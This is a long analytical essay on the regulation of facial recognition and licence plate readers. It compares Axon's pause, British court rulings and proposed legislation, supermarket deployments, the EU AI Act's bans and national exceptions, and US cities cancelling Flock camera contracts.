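Axon's pause lasted 77 months, but it probably delayed the first trial by less than that. The ethics board may have been right that the technology was not ready in 2019, since a body camera moves with the officer, often films in poor light and captures many faces from below or from the side. If Axon would otherwise have started the trial at the end of 2022, its decision caused a delay of about three years, but nobody outside the company knows when the trial would have started.

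### When a withdrawal causes a delay

Amazon's withdrawal and Axon's had very different effects because their customers had very different alternatives. A rough estimate of the average delay across police departments is

D = s × min(P, R)

Here s is the share of departments that depend on the supplier, P is the length of the supplier's pause, and R is the time a department needs to replace the supplier. The formula assumes that all departments want the technology when the pause begins and that the other suppliers carry on as before.

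Suppose that Amazon supplied 2% of departments and that each could switch to a rival in six months. The average delay across all departments would be 0.02 × 6, or 0.12 months, which is about four days. A longer pause by Amazon would not increase the delay, because its customers would already have switched. Suppose also that Axon has a 61% share and that a department needs five years to finish its contract, buy other cameras and move its stored video. The average delay would then be 0.61 × 60, or about 37 months. Only the 61% comes from real data, and Axon supplied it, but no plausible set of numbers would make the two delays similar.

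The calculation for Axon also depends on a rival selling what Axon won't. A small maker, Wolfcom, was offering live facial recognition on body cameras by 2020. But Motorola Solutions, a much larger competitor, told the Associated Press in December 2025 that it could add the feature and had chosen not to use it to identify people proactively. When the main rivals hold back too, a police department gains little by switching, and nearly the whole market goes without the feature until one of them sells it.

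In the Edmonton trial, Axon made the cameras, but the matching algorithm came from Corsight, a facial recognition company. Such algorithms are easy to buy. Three police forces in Ontario use one from another supplier, Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. Cameras are much harder to replace once thousands of officers wear them and they are connected to the system that stores their video.

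Axon could keep face matching out of its cameras, but it could not stop anyone from taking a still from the video and searching for the face elsewhere, as Andrew Conlyn's lawyers did with Clearview. Its decision held back live scanning by officers on patrol but had almost no effect on searches of recorded video.

Meta holds a similar position among consumers, since it has both the glasses and the accounts that connect faces to names. In 2024 two Harvard students identified strangers in Boston with Ray-Ban Meta glasses and PimEyes, a face search engine, so a determined stalker can already do this without NameTag. But most owners of the glasses will never build such a system, so Meta's decision determines whether they can identify strangers.

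## Britain: live facial recognition after a court defeat

British police have scanned faces in public places for about ten years, mostly under policies they wrote themselves, because Parliament has never passed a law specifically on facial recognition. British city councils do not run the police, so opponents went to court instead of campaigning for local bans. They won a major case in 2020 and lost another in April 2026. Between the two rulings, live facial recognition grew from a pilot in Wales into a routine police tactic in London.

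### The Bridges ruling

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, at various public events. The system could check 50 faces a second, and it scanned about 500,000 in all. Each watchlist held 400 to 800 people, including suspects, vulnerable people and people "of possible interest" for intelligence.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near the cameras twice, in a city-centre street just before Christmas 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. He was not on a watchlist, and the police did not stop him. With support from the campaign group Liberty, he argued that the scanning was unlawful. A lower court rejected his whole claim in September 2019, but on 11 August 2020 three appeal judges unanimously upheld three of his five grounds, according to the Court of Appeal's *The Queen (on the application of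 Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020).

The most important ground concerned the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Police may interfere with this right only "in accordance with the law", which requires rules clear enough to stop officers from acting arbitrarily. South Wales Police had no clear rules on where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required". In its data protection assessment, the force had assumed that scanning did not infringe privacy rights. It had also not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although the judges saw no clear evidence that it was.

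Bridges lost on proportionality, which may matter more in the long run. The judges weighed potentially great benefits to the public against a minor effect on him, and found the scanning proportionate. They added that the effect did not carry more weight just because many other people experienced it too. Much of campaigners' objection is to the number of people scanned, but under this reasoning police could scan ten times as many faces without the increase itself making the practice disproportionate.

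South Wales Police did not appeal. The force stopped scanning crowds, revised its rules and later started again. The ruling caused only part of the pause, because Covid restrictions had already emptied many of the public events where the force would have used its cameras.

### A list of faults to fix

The appeal judges declined to design a policy for the police, but they identified faults that every force could then avoid. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) points out that the ruling disappointed campaigners who wanted new legislation, because it accepted that police policies could in theory be a sufficient legal basis. By September 2024, London's Metropolitan Police had addressed each fault the judges identified.

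| What South Wales lacked in 2020 | What London's police had by September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Clear rules on who could go on a watchlist | A list of eligible groups, some tied to the main types of crime in the area |
| Rules on where officers could use the cameras | Three permitted situations, with a formula for identifying crime hotspots |
| A data protection assessment that recognised the effect on privacy rights | A new assessment, dated the same day as the policy |
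| Enquiries into bias by race and sex | Tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which the force commissioned in 2023 |

A police force's legal department could fix the faults that Bridges proved, and none of these changes required the force to scan fewer people. If the judges had found the scanning disproportionate, police would have had to cut back or stop.

### How much London's police scan

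London's police have used live facial recognition since 2016 and moved from trials to regular operations in January 2020. The figures come from court documents, the police and the government.

| Period | Place | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 to April 2019 | South Wales | About 50 deployments and 500,000 faces | Court of Appeal |
| 2023 and 2024 | London | Watchlists of about 10,000 to 17,000 names | Police records, cited by the High Court |
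| January to early September 2024 | London | One false alert per 33,435 faces | Evidence to the High Court |
| 2025 | London | Over 3 million faces, 12 false alerts | Metropolitan Police |
| 2025 | London | 231 deployments, about 4 million faces | Barrister for the campaigners |
| Start of 2024 to April 2026 | London | Over 2,100 arrests | Metropolitan Police |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | Croydon, south London | 173 arrests | Home Office |

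The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the number of faces scanned in 2025 as "more than three million". Dan Squires, the campaigners' barrister, told the court it was nearly four million, and that police had scanned more than 50,000 faces in four and a half hours at Oxford Circus, LBC reported. The two totals may not conflict, since "more than three million" could mean nearly four. Twelve false alerts amount to about one per 250,000 faces on the police total and one per 333,000 on his, so the larger count makes the system look more accurate as well as more intrusive.

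False alerts were at least seven times rarer on either count than in early 2024. A stricter match threshold probably explains part of the improvement. The force used 0.6 until June 2024 and now typically uses 0.64. The published totals don't show how many more wanted people the cameras miss as a result.

The police say that more than 1,400 of the people arrested, about two-thirds, have been charged or cautioned. They have also said that they cannot easily track what happens after these arrests without going through individual case files, so outsiders would find the 1,400 figure hard to check.

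The Croydon arrests came from a six-month trial of fixed cameras in place of the force's usual vans. The cameras led to about 29 arrests a month, compared with about 76 a month across the whole force since the start of 2024. Overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, we can't tell how much of the fall the scanning caused.

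### Shaun Thompson's case

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past police cameras near London Bridge on his way home from a shift with Street Fathers, a charity that tries to keep teenagers out of knife crime. The system matched him with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted the match but questioned him anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after about half an hour, once he showed them a picture of his passport on his phone.

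Three weeks later the force decided to review its policy, which had governed live scanning since the early deployments. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued in May. The police asked for time to finish the review and accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear. They published a new one on 11 September 2024 and paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped their challenge to the old policy. The lawsuit had, in effect, encouraged the police to improve their policy before they had to defend it in court. The trial in January 2026 covered only the new version.

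The new policy lets police use live scanning in three situations:

- in hotspots for crime or missing people;
- to protect critical infrastructure, or public events where there is intelligence of a threat;
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted or missing person will be present.

To find crime hotspots, analysts divide London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. If no hexagon met both criteria, half of them would qualify.

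The claimants accepted that live scanning could be lawful, but argued that this policy let officers set up cameras almost anywhere busy. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated that the hotspot rules allowed police to scan in 85% of London. After the force objected that cameras physically could not go in much of that area, further calculations lowered the estimate to 62%.

Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* on 21 April. The legal test was whether the policy gave officers discretion so broad that they set its limits themselves. The judges held that it did not, because every deployment must have a permitted purpose, an eligible location and a watchlist built according to the rules, and a senior officer must judge the scanning proportionate. Utley's percentages covered only the location, so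 the judges did not find them helpful.

The claimants also objected that police could identify hotspots partly from "operational experience", which sounded to them like an officer's hunch. The judges read the phrase as the force's collective knowledge of crime in London. They also noted that the claimants, unlike Bridges, had not named any specific missing safeguard.

The ruling is persuasive on whether the rules are clear, which is the question the judges had to answer. The 62% figure is more relevant to a separate question, whether scanning four million faces a year is a good idea.

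### What the judges left undecided

The High Court's summary of its judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), shows that the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under equality law. The judges therefore did not decide whether the scanning was necessary, or whether police used it too often in areas with large ethnic minority populations. They accepted that police might have used the same watchlist at two different places, but reached no conclusion because the claimants had not made this part of their case. They also refused to consider how the policy would apply to permanent cameras, although the Croydon trial of such cameras had begun three months before the hearing.

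Commentators disagree about who was responsible for the narrow scope. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told Ball that the court had interpreted its own role strictly. William Page, who teaches law at Birmingham, wrote for the legal blog Inforrm that the claimants' arguments were surprisingly narrow. The judgment mostly supports Page, since the claimants didn't ask the court to strike down the policy as disproportionate and it couldn't do so unasked.

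Thompson has said he intends to appeal. Even if he won on the same grounds, the police could probably respond as they did in 2024, by rewriting the parts of the policy the judges criticised. A challenge on proportionality or discrimination would threaten the scanning itself, but a claimant would have to overcome the Bridges ruling on proportionality or produce good evidence of discrimination.

### A law after ten years of use

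The government consulted the public on a new legal framework from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. In its consultation paper, the Home Office (2025) promised a response within 12 weeks, by early May. The response came on 4 November, six months late, and by then the High Court had ruled in favour of the police.

Ministers reported strong support for police use of facial recognition, and said people wanted stronger safeguards on how widely police use it. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), people also supported a specific law but disagreed about what it should contain. The government also drew on a representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. This is better evidence of public opinion than a consultation, because people with strong views are more likely to answer one.

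The government plans to create an independent watchdog that would take over the work of several existing regulators. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. All systems would need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and police would have to follow a new legal code of practice.

Police use would also have to be proportionate and "intelligence led", which the government says means only where officers believe wanted people could be present. That may be a weak limit in a big city. London has about nine million residents, so a watchlist of 10,000 names equals about one resident in 900. If people on the list were spread evenly through the population, a crowd of 50,000 at Oxford Circus would include about 55 of them. The true number would be lower, because many wanted people live elsewhere or avoid the police, but officers could nearly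 always say that somebody on the list might be there. Requiring officers to expect a particular person would restrict them much more.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked for missing details, including how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether each use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The rules are due to form part of a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not introduced by mid-November. The bill would apply only to England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In September, Scotland's biometrics commissioner renewed his call for legislation on live scanning, O'Sullivan reported in *Scotland's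 biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation* (2026).

Such a law could arguably restrain the police. At present nobody can easily stop a force that ignores its own policy, except through a lawsuit that may take two years. Webster has also seen practice differ between forces, and a national code would put pressure on the careless ones. In August 2026, the UK data protection regulator was still urging police to follow its recommendations on facial recognition (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). A watchdog that can go to court could ask a judge to enforce such recommendations.

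But the plan would mainly secure what police already do. The published proposals appear to forbid few, if any, of the deployments in London in 2025. The framework would give police specific powers to use facial recognition, and the government says it should support the adoption of newer surveillance tools. Ministers had already spent £11 million on tripling the number of scanning vans available to forces in England and Wales before any new law was in place.

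Legislation would also weaken the argument that won the Bridges case. Campaigners have long complained that the technology spread without specific legislation, as Big Brother Watch does in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026). Once Parliament has set out who may scan, where and why, a claimant will find it much harder to argue that the rules are too vague. The European Union has banned live police scanning by law, with exceptions, while Britain is starting by permitting it and adding conditions.

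### Market towns and immigration enforcement

Live scanning has spread beyond London. Essex police used it in Brentwood in May 2026, and Cambridgeshire police used it in Wisbech's market square in late November, according to *Tesco rolls out facial recognition across…* (2026), a surveillance news digest from Crow's Nest. The extra vans will make deployments easier for forces that could not justify buying their own.

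Police have also begun using live facial recognition for more purposes. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, London police used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. The other 79 were apparently complying, so the stops served as spot checks on them. In mid-May, the force used live scanning around a far-right rally in central London. Carlo had warned in the High Court case that scanning could discourage people from protesting.

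Home Office documents now describe using live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, which concerns a person's right to be in the country and need not involve a crime. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports a warning from Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, that errors in official records could cause the system to flag the wrong people. More accurate software would not prevent this, because officers could still stop a correctly identified person whom a database wrongly lists as having no right to stay.

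### Cameras in the supermarket

Private businesses have meanwhile expanded their use of live facial recognition. Sainsbury's, Britain's second-largest supermarket chain, began trials of a system from Facewatch in 2025. By July 2026 it had the system in 55 stores and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). The system alerts staff when someone on a watchlist comes in.

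Sainsbury's says that 90% of the people the system identifies do not return, but the figure doesn't show whether they stopped stealing or went to another shop. Big Brother Watch called for a boycott, and the company drew more criticism after staff accused and ejected the wrong shopper, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). Sainsbury's apologised, promised more staff training and continued the expansion. In November there were reports that it had banned another shopper by mistake.

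Tesco, the largest chain, announced a programme on 30 November 2026 covering about 3,000 stores, about 15 times as many as Sainsbury's target. It is adopting retrospective search, the less contested form of the technology, together with a crime-reporting platform called Auror, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026). Some headlines wrongly suggested that Tesco would scan every customer on arrival, as Sainsbury's does. Jucan's *Unul dintre cele mai mari lanțuri de supermarketuri din lume* (2026), published by the Romanian outlet HotNews, described the plan as an extension of crime-reporting software to all of Tesco's British stores.

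Shops' use of facial recognition is also becoming harder to separate from police use. In July, Facewatch said it would soon alert police within about four seconds when certain flagged shoppers entered a store (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*). Officers could then go to a shop because of a match on a private watchlist, much as they responded to Project NOLA's alerts in New Orleans, even though no court has examined who is on the list.

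The government's consultation dealt mainly with the police, as Page complained in *Two cameras, two rules*. In November ministers also promised a separate legal code for businesses, but they have not yet explained how anyone would enforce it. By the time the code takes effect, two of the country's largest supermarket chains will probably have used facial recognition for a year or more.

### Whether opposition was ever broad

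The Metropolitan Police say that about 80% of Londoners support live facial recognition "to help keep them safe". The force has an interest in a high figure, and mentioning safety in the question encourages people to agree. A question about scanning 50,000 people in an afternoon at Oxford Circus might get less support. But even if the figure is 20 percentage points too high, a clear majority is in favour. The government's consultation also showed support for the technology, alongside a wish for tighter rules.

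The British public can object to surveillance in large numbers. Ball notes that when the government proposed digital identity cards, more than two million people signed a petition against them within days. The campaign against live facial recognition has depended instead on a few organisations, such as Liberty and Big Brother Watch, and on individuals willing to go to court. They won the Bridges case and pushed London's police into rewriting their policy, but they lacked the public pressure that might have made ministers hesitate to pay for more vans.

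Some of their demands have also become more modest. Carlo has campaigned against live scanning in London since it began, yet in the High Court she and Thompson did not argue that it was always unlawful. When Tesco announced its plans, Carlo said facial recognition should be reserved for police and intelligence agencies dealing with the most serious crimes.

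## The European Union: a ban written into law with exceptions

The European Union legislated before most of its police had started scanning faces, whereas British police started first and ministers are now drafting a law to fit. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes that each member state may choose to allow. Police have fewer ways around this ban than around American city bans, which bind only the city's own staff, so detectives could turn to a suburb or the state police. The EU's ban applies across nearly all of its 27 countries, and the Act also outlaws scraped databases.

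### What Article 5 forbids

Among other things, Article 5 of the Act bans selling or using an AI system that builds a facial recognition database through "untargeted scraping" of the internet or CCTV footage (quoted from the online edition by INNOQ, a software consultancy). Clearview AI's business fits this description, and the ban has no exception for police. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the ban is consistent with the fines national regulators had already imposed on Clearview under data protection law.

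Article 5 also forbids police to use "real-time remote biometric identification", which includes live facial recognition, in publicly accessible places. Matching faces shortly after filming still counts as real time, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The ban doesn't apply to shops because it covers only law enforcement, but a supermarket that wanted a system like Sainsbury's would have to comply with data protection law.

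A member state may let its police scan faces live where this is strictly necessary for:

- a targeted search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 types of crime, including murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

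For all of these purposes, a judicial authority or an independent administrative body must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start scanning and apply within 24 hours, but if the application is rejected, they must stop and delete the data. Police can use these exceptions only in countries that have passed their own law allowing it.

The Act is much more lenient about retrospective search, which it classes as "high-risk" but does not prohibit. Police searching for a suspect must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, which covers the ordinary case of a detective trying to identify a robber from a picture.

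Even that limited rule has not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines*. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It added new prohibited practices and left both facial recognition bans in place.

### How the demand for a full ban narrowed

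Campaigners had wanted much more. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition led by the civil liberties network European Digital Rights (EDRi), demanded an end to biometric mass surveillance in public places. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to ban only live scanning by police, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing imminent threats and finding suspects in any of 32 types of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic account of the Act, notes that the Commission did not propose to ban scraped face databases.

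The European Parliament came close to the campaigners' position in June 2023, when it voted to remove every exception for live scanning. National governments wanted the exceptions back, and the final deal that December restored them in a tighter form. The list of crimes shrank from 32 to 16, and the sentence threshold rose from three years to four.

The campaign's clearest gain was therefore the ban on scraping. On live scanning, it got a stricter version of the Commission's first draft.

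### New national laws in 2026

Within a ten-week period in 2026, Sweden, Germany and Italy all moved to allow live scanning. Ireland legislated on retrospective search, and Germany is also considering searches of the open internet.

| Country | Measure | What it would allow | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Law of 28 May 2026 | Live scanning for a named person | In force since 1 July, no use publicly known |
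| Germany | Federal police law, approved by the Bundestag on 10 July 2026 | Live scanning by federal police | Critics expect a constitutional challenge |
| Ireland | Police recording devices act, July 2026 | Retrospective search | Passed |
| Italy | Decree approved on 4 August 2026 | Live scanning and retrospective search | Live deployment reported on 1 October |
| Germany | Three bills, 2026 | Searching the open internet by face | No final vote known |

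Sweden's government acted in response to gang shootings that had killed 23 bystanders in three years, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. The law follows the Act's exceptions closely. *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), published in the official statute book, Svensk författningssamling, requires a court's permission for criminal investigations and a prosecutor's for preventing crime or enforcing a sentence. Each permit must name the person sought, the purpose, the area and the period, which can't exceed a month. Police must usually notify anyone they identify in an investigation.

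The requirement to name a person makes London's methods impractical in Sweden. London's police have used watchlists of 10,000 names or more. If Swedish prosecutors spent half an hour on each name, a list of 10,000 would take 5,000 hours. The permits would expire within a month, so more than 30 prosecutors would have to work on the list full time.

### Italy's long road to live scanning

Italian police wanted live scanning well before the AI Act. In 2021 the country's data protection authority blocked the interior ministry's system, Sari Real Time, and called for rules on watchlists, false matches and possible bias, according to Biometric Update's *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*. The ministry also had a system at Rome's Olympic stadium that, after a crime, could compare a wanted person's face with those of all the spectators. It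 suspended that system in 2025 after the same authority objected, the investigative news outlet IrpiMedia reported.

The government's draft decree of June 2026 would have given both kinds of system a legal basis. Opposition parties protested outside the prime minister's office under the slogan "No to Italy's Big Brother", and the EU warned Italy about the draft, according to Eunews (2026). The data protection authority objected in particular to processing the faces of everyone at a venue in advance, and the government changed that part. According to *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, cameras may now record people without analysing their faces. Police can run a search only after a confirmed offence, and they must delete unused images after seven days.

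For live scanning to prevent a threat or find a missing person, a prosecutor must specify the people sought and the area. Permission lasts up to 15 days and can be extended by another 15. Some members of the governing coalition had wanted a judge to decide. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so the government can argue that their approval satisfies the Act, but they are a less independent check on police than a judge.

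The decree may also leave a loophole. Police must delete data from unauthorised scans unless it was "lawfully obtained on another legal basis", and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* points out that the decree doesn't define those cases. The decree couldn't take effect until it was published, and the dispute reportedly helped delay publication. On 1 October, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported a live deployment, more than five years after the regulator blocked the first system.

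### German police and the open internet

Germany's federal police patrol railway stations and borders. On 10 July 2026, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted to modernise the 1994 law that governs them, according to SPD-Fraktion's *Das Bundespolizeigesetz bekommt einen lange überfälligen Modernisierungsschub* (2026), a statement by one of the governing parties. The new version allows live facial recognition. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* reports that members of the Greens questioned its legal status and The Left warned that it would normalise surveillance.

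The three other German bills are a harder test of the AI Act because they bear on its ban on scraping. Police looking for a suspect online now have to search social networks by hand, according to The Record's *German officials advance legislation that would expand law enforcement use*. The bills would let them upload a face and have software search publicly available pictures. An earlier draft was heavily criticized in 2024. This time the government has detailed plans, and the Bundestag's copy of one bill budgets about €23 million for 2027 and 92 posts at two police agencies, partly for other data analysis.

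Searching the internet by face requires a database of face templates, because software can't download and process billions of pictures afresh for each suspect. An expert report commissioned by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch concluded that no method is viable without such a database, according to Biometric Update's *Germany considers allowing face biometric web searches by police*. The database would have to hold everyone else's face as well as the suspect's, and the Act prohibits building it by untargeted scraping, even if each search targets only one suspect.

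The Federation of German Detectives complains, reasonably, in Biometric Update's *Draft bill allowing German police to search web with facial recognition panned* that investigative researchers can use the internet to identify people while police can't. But Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, argues in heise's *Live facial recognition by police only possible unlawfully* that face search engines are illegal in the EU for good reason and that police should not legitimise them. If the bills pass, a court will probably have to decide.

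### Ireland's separate category

Ireland's act covers police searches of recorded video. The country's justice minister says the act permits only "biometric analysis", which he distinguishes from the "biometric identification" that the AI Act regulates. Irish police can run such analysis in their own investigations only for serious crimes, but a late amendment lets them run it to help other law enforcement agencies with any criminal offence.

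*Ireland's Biometric Laundromat*, a critical article in the newsletter The Gist, warns that foreign police forces could send their footage to Ireland to avoid needing authorisation at home. This would be the same kind of leakage as Austin detectives' use of a suburban police force, but between countries. No such request is publicly known, and a court might not accept that renaming a face search takes it outside EU law.

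The newsletter may overstate how much EU law Ireland is evading, though. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the live scanning ban rests on the EU's data protection powers. Because of older opt-outs from EU justice policy, the Act's preamble exempts Denmark from its rules on police biometrics, and Ireland in some circumstances.

### Few penalties so far

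The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Technology's Legal Edge, *Italian government gives initial approval to national implementing decrees*, 2026). No fine for breaking either facial recognition ban is publicly known. *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice* (Preuss, 2026), a Czech lawyer's commentary, describes a first decision that applied the Act to biometric identification.

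Data protection authorities have done more of the visible enforcement. In Austria, police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. The digital rights group epicenter.works filed a complaint, and the country's authority ruled the search unlawful, according to the group's *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.

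The lack of fines is weak evidence about whether police obey the bans, since they may be complying or may not have been caught. Governments' behaviour is better evidence. Sweden, Germany and Italy would hardly have passed laws on live scanning if their police could have ignored the ban.

### Comparing the EU with Britain

London's police scanned 1.7 million faces in the first four months of 2026, and Essex police scanned 2.2 million in 2024 and 2025, according to Statewatch's *Police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. In the EU, the only known use under the new national laws is Italy's reported deployment. The Act requires the Commission to publish annual reports on live police scanning, which should eventually allow a proper count.

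Much of the gap existed before the ban, so the Act can't account for all of it. London's police made live scanning routine in January 2020. Italy's regulator blocked Sari Real Time a year later, when Britain's law on police data still followed the same EU directive as Italy's. British courts accepted that general policing powers and published policies could be enough to authorise scanning, while Italy's regulator insisted on a specific legal basis.

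Police organisation also matters. Britain has more than 40 local forces, each with its own policy, so one enthusiastic force can start using facial recognition alone, whereas Sweden has a single national police authority. By the time the EU's ban began, British forces also had years of practice, trained staff and working equipment, so their use of the technology would probably have grown faster than in the EU in 2025 even without the ban.

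Sweden gives the best estimate of the delay to narrow uses. If its police would otherwise have started on the day the ban took effect, the Act delayed them by 17 months. The true delay is probably shorter, since Sweden had no system ready to use and might have wanted a national law anyway. The government had planned that law for January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden proposes law on live facial recognition to curb gang violence*, and some of the wait was ordinary legislative delay.

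The EU's restriction on scanning on London's scale had lasted 22 months by early December 2026, and it has no end date. The Swedish law makes a watchlist of thousands impractical, and Italy's limits on time, place and the people sought would make one difficult. The EU would have to amend Article 5 to permit such scanning generally, which no single government can do.

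## Licence plate readers in US cities: backlash after wide adoption

The EU restricted live facial recognition early, but Americans did not organise in large numbers against licence plate readers until thousands of police agencies were using them every day. Opponents' main target is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that supplies the cameras and the software for searching their records.

### A record of every passing car

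A plate reader photographs the back of each car that passes. Software reads the plate, notes the make, model and colour, and stores the record with the time and place. After a crime, a detective can enter a plate number and see where cameras recorded the car, similar to a retrospective facial recognition search. The system can also compare each plate with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles and alert officers when one passes, similar to live facial recognition.

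A few weeks of sightings can show where somebody lives and whom they visit, even though a plate identifies only a car. The readers' alerts can also be wrong. A Los Angeles inspector general alleged that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had mistakenly flagged their vehicles as stolen (Smalley, 2026, *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*).

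Flock's customers can also let other agencies search their cameras. The New Bedford Light reported that New Bedford, Massachusetts, which has only 20 cameras, opted out of nationwide sharing in November 2025, but about 125 police departments could still see its data.

This sharing helps explain how Flock spread, since every new customer makes the network more useful to the others. The cameras are also cheap enough for small towns. Cheraw, South Carolina, budgeted $155,000 for 56 readers, or about $2,800 each, according to Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026). Police departments usually bought them as routine equipment, with little debate. New Bedford's councillors reportedly approved theirs unknowingly, as a vague line item in a budget. In Texas, a state agency secretly spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on Flock cameras.

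By February 2026, Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026), an article on the campaign site DeFlock The USA, reported that the network had more than 120,000 cameras in September 2026. Twenty billion scans a month would be about 5,500 a day for each camera, or roughly 70 a month for every registered vehicle in the United States.

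### What turned residents against the cameras

Immigration enforcement was the first big trigger. As federal arrests increased in 2025, residents feared that agents were using local cameras to find people to deport. That October, the council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, unanimously suspended its readers over data sharing with federal agencies, eight months after approving the purchase, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Suspends Police Use of Automated Cameras* (2025). Others worried about abortion. GBH (2026), Boston's public broadcaster, reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched for a woman after what authorities described as a self-administered abortion, though an officer wrote that the search was for her safety.

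Some cities also found that outsiders had searched their data without permission. Mountain View, California, unanimously ended its contract in February 2026 over unauthorised access (Lee, 2026, *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*). Around the same time, Amazon's camera business, Ring, cut ties with Flock after a Super Bowl advertisement about finding lost dogs. The advertisement had nothing to do with Flock's technology, but more cities then suspended or ended their contracts (Gioino, 2026, *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*).

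By summer 2026, the most damaging stories were about police officers looking up people they knew. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, secured an indictment of one officer on 100 felony charges. In Sunnyside, Washington, prosecutors charged a former officer with stalking after 189 plate searches. Police reviews and audits have uncovered several such cases because searches leave a log. The logs make plate readers easier to oversee than informal phone requests between officers, but they also regularly expose scandals that opponents can use.

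### Counting the cancellations

Published totals vary widely because they count different things. The table's figures come from EFF's *Procurement Power* (2025), the Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026), a councillor quoted in Pipe Dream's *Binghamton City Council urges Kraham to terminate Flock Safety contract* (2026), and Secure Justice, the watchdog that sued San Francisco over its surveillance rules. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reported Secure Justice's total on 30 August.

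| Source | Period | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | February to December 2025 | At least 23 | Places that ended, cancelled or rejected Flock programmes |
| Washington Examiner | January to about early August 2026 | About 23 | City councils that voted to cancel, reject or switch off readers |
| Councillor in Pipe Dream | Five years to August 2026 | Over 80 | Municipalities that ended contracts |
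| Secure Justice, in TechSpot | 2021 to 30 August 2026 | 214, of which 165 in 2026 | Cities and counties that dropped Flock |

Secure Justice campaigns against plate readers, so it has an interest in a high total. Its *Flock Termination Tracker* also uses a broad definition, which includes sheriffs and other institutions and counts suspensions as well as cancellations. But the tracker gives a source for its entries, and it is the only one of the four that shows monthly changes. About 90 of the 214 departures came in August 2026, four times as many as in July.

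Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki said in August that new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one, but the company did not give the number of new customers. If it had lost 165 customers, that ratio would mean 1,650 new ones in eight months, a third of the 5,000 communities that Flock says use its products. That seems too many, since it already had more than 5,000 police customers in February. More likely, Flock counts only contracts that expired, not those that cities suspended or cancelled early.

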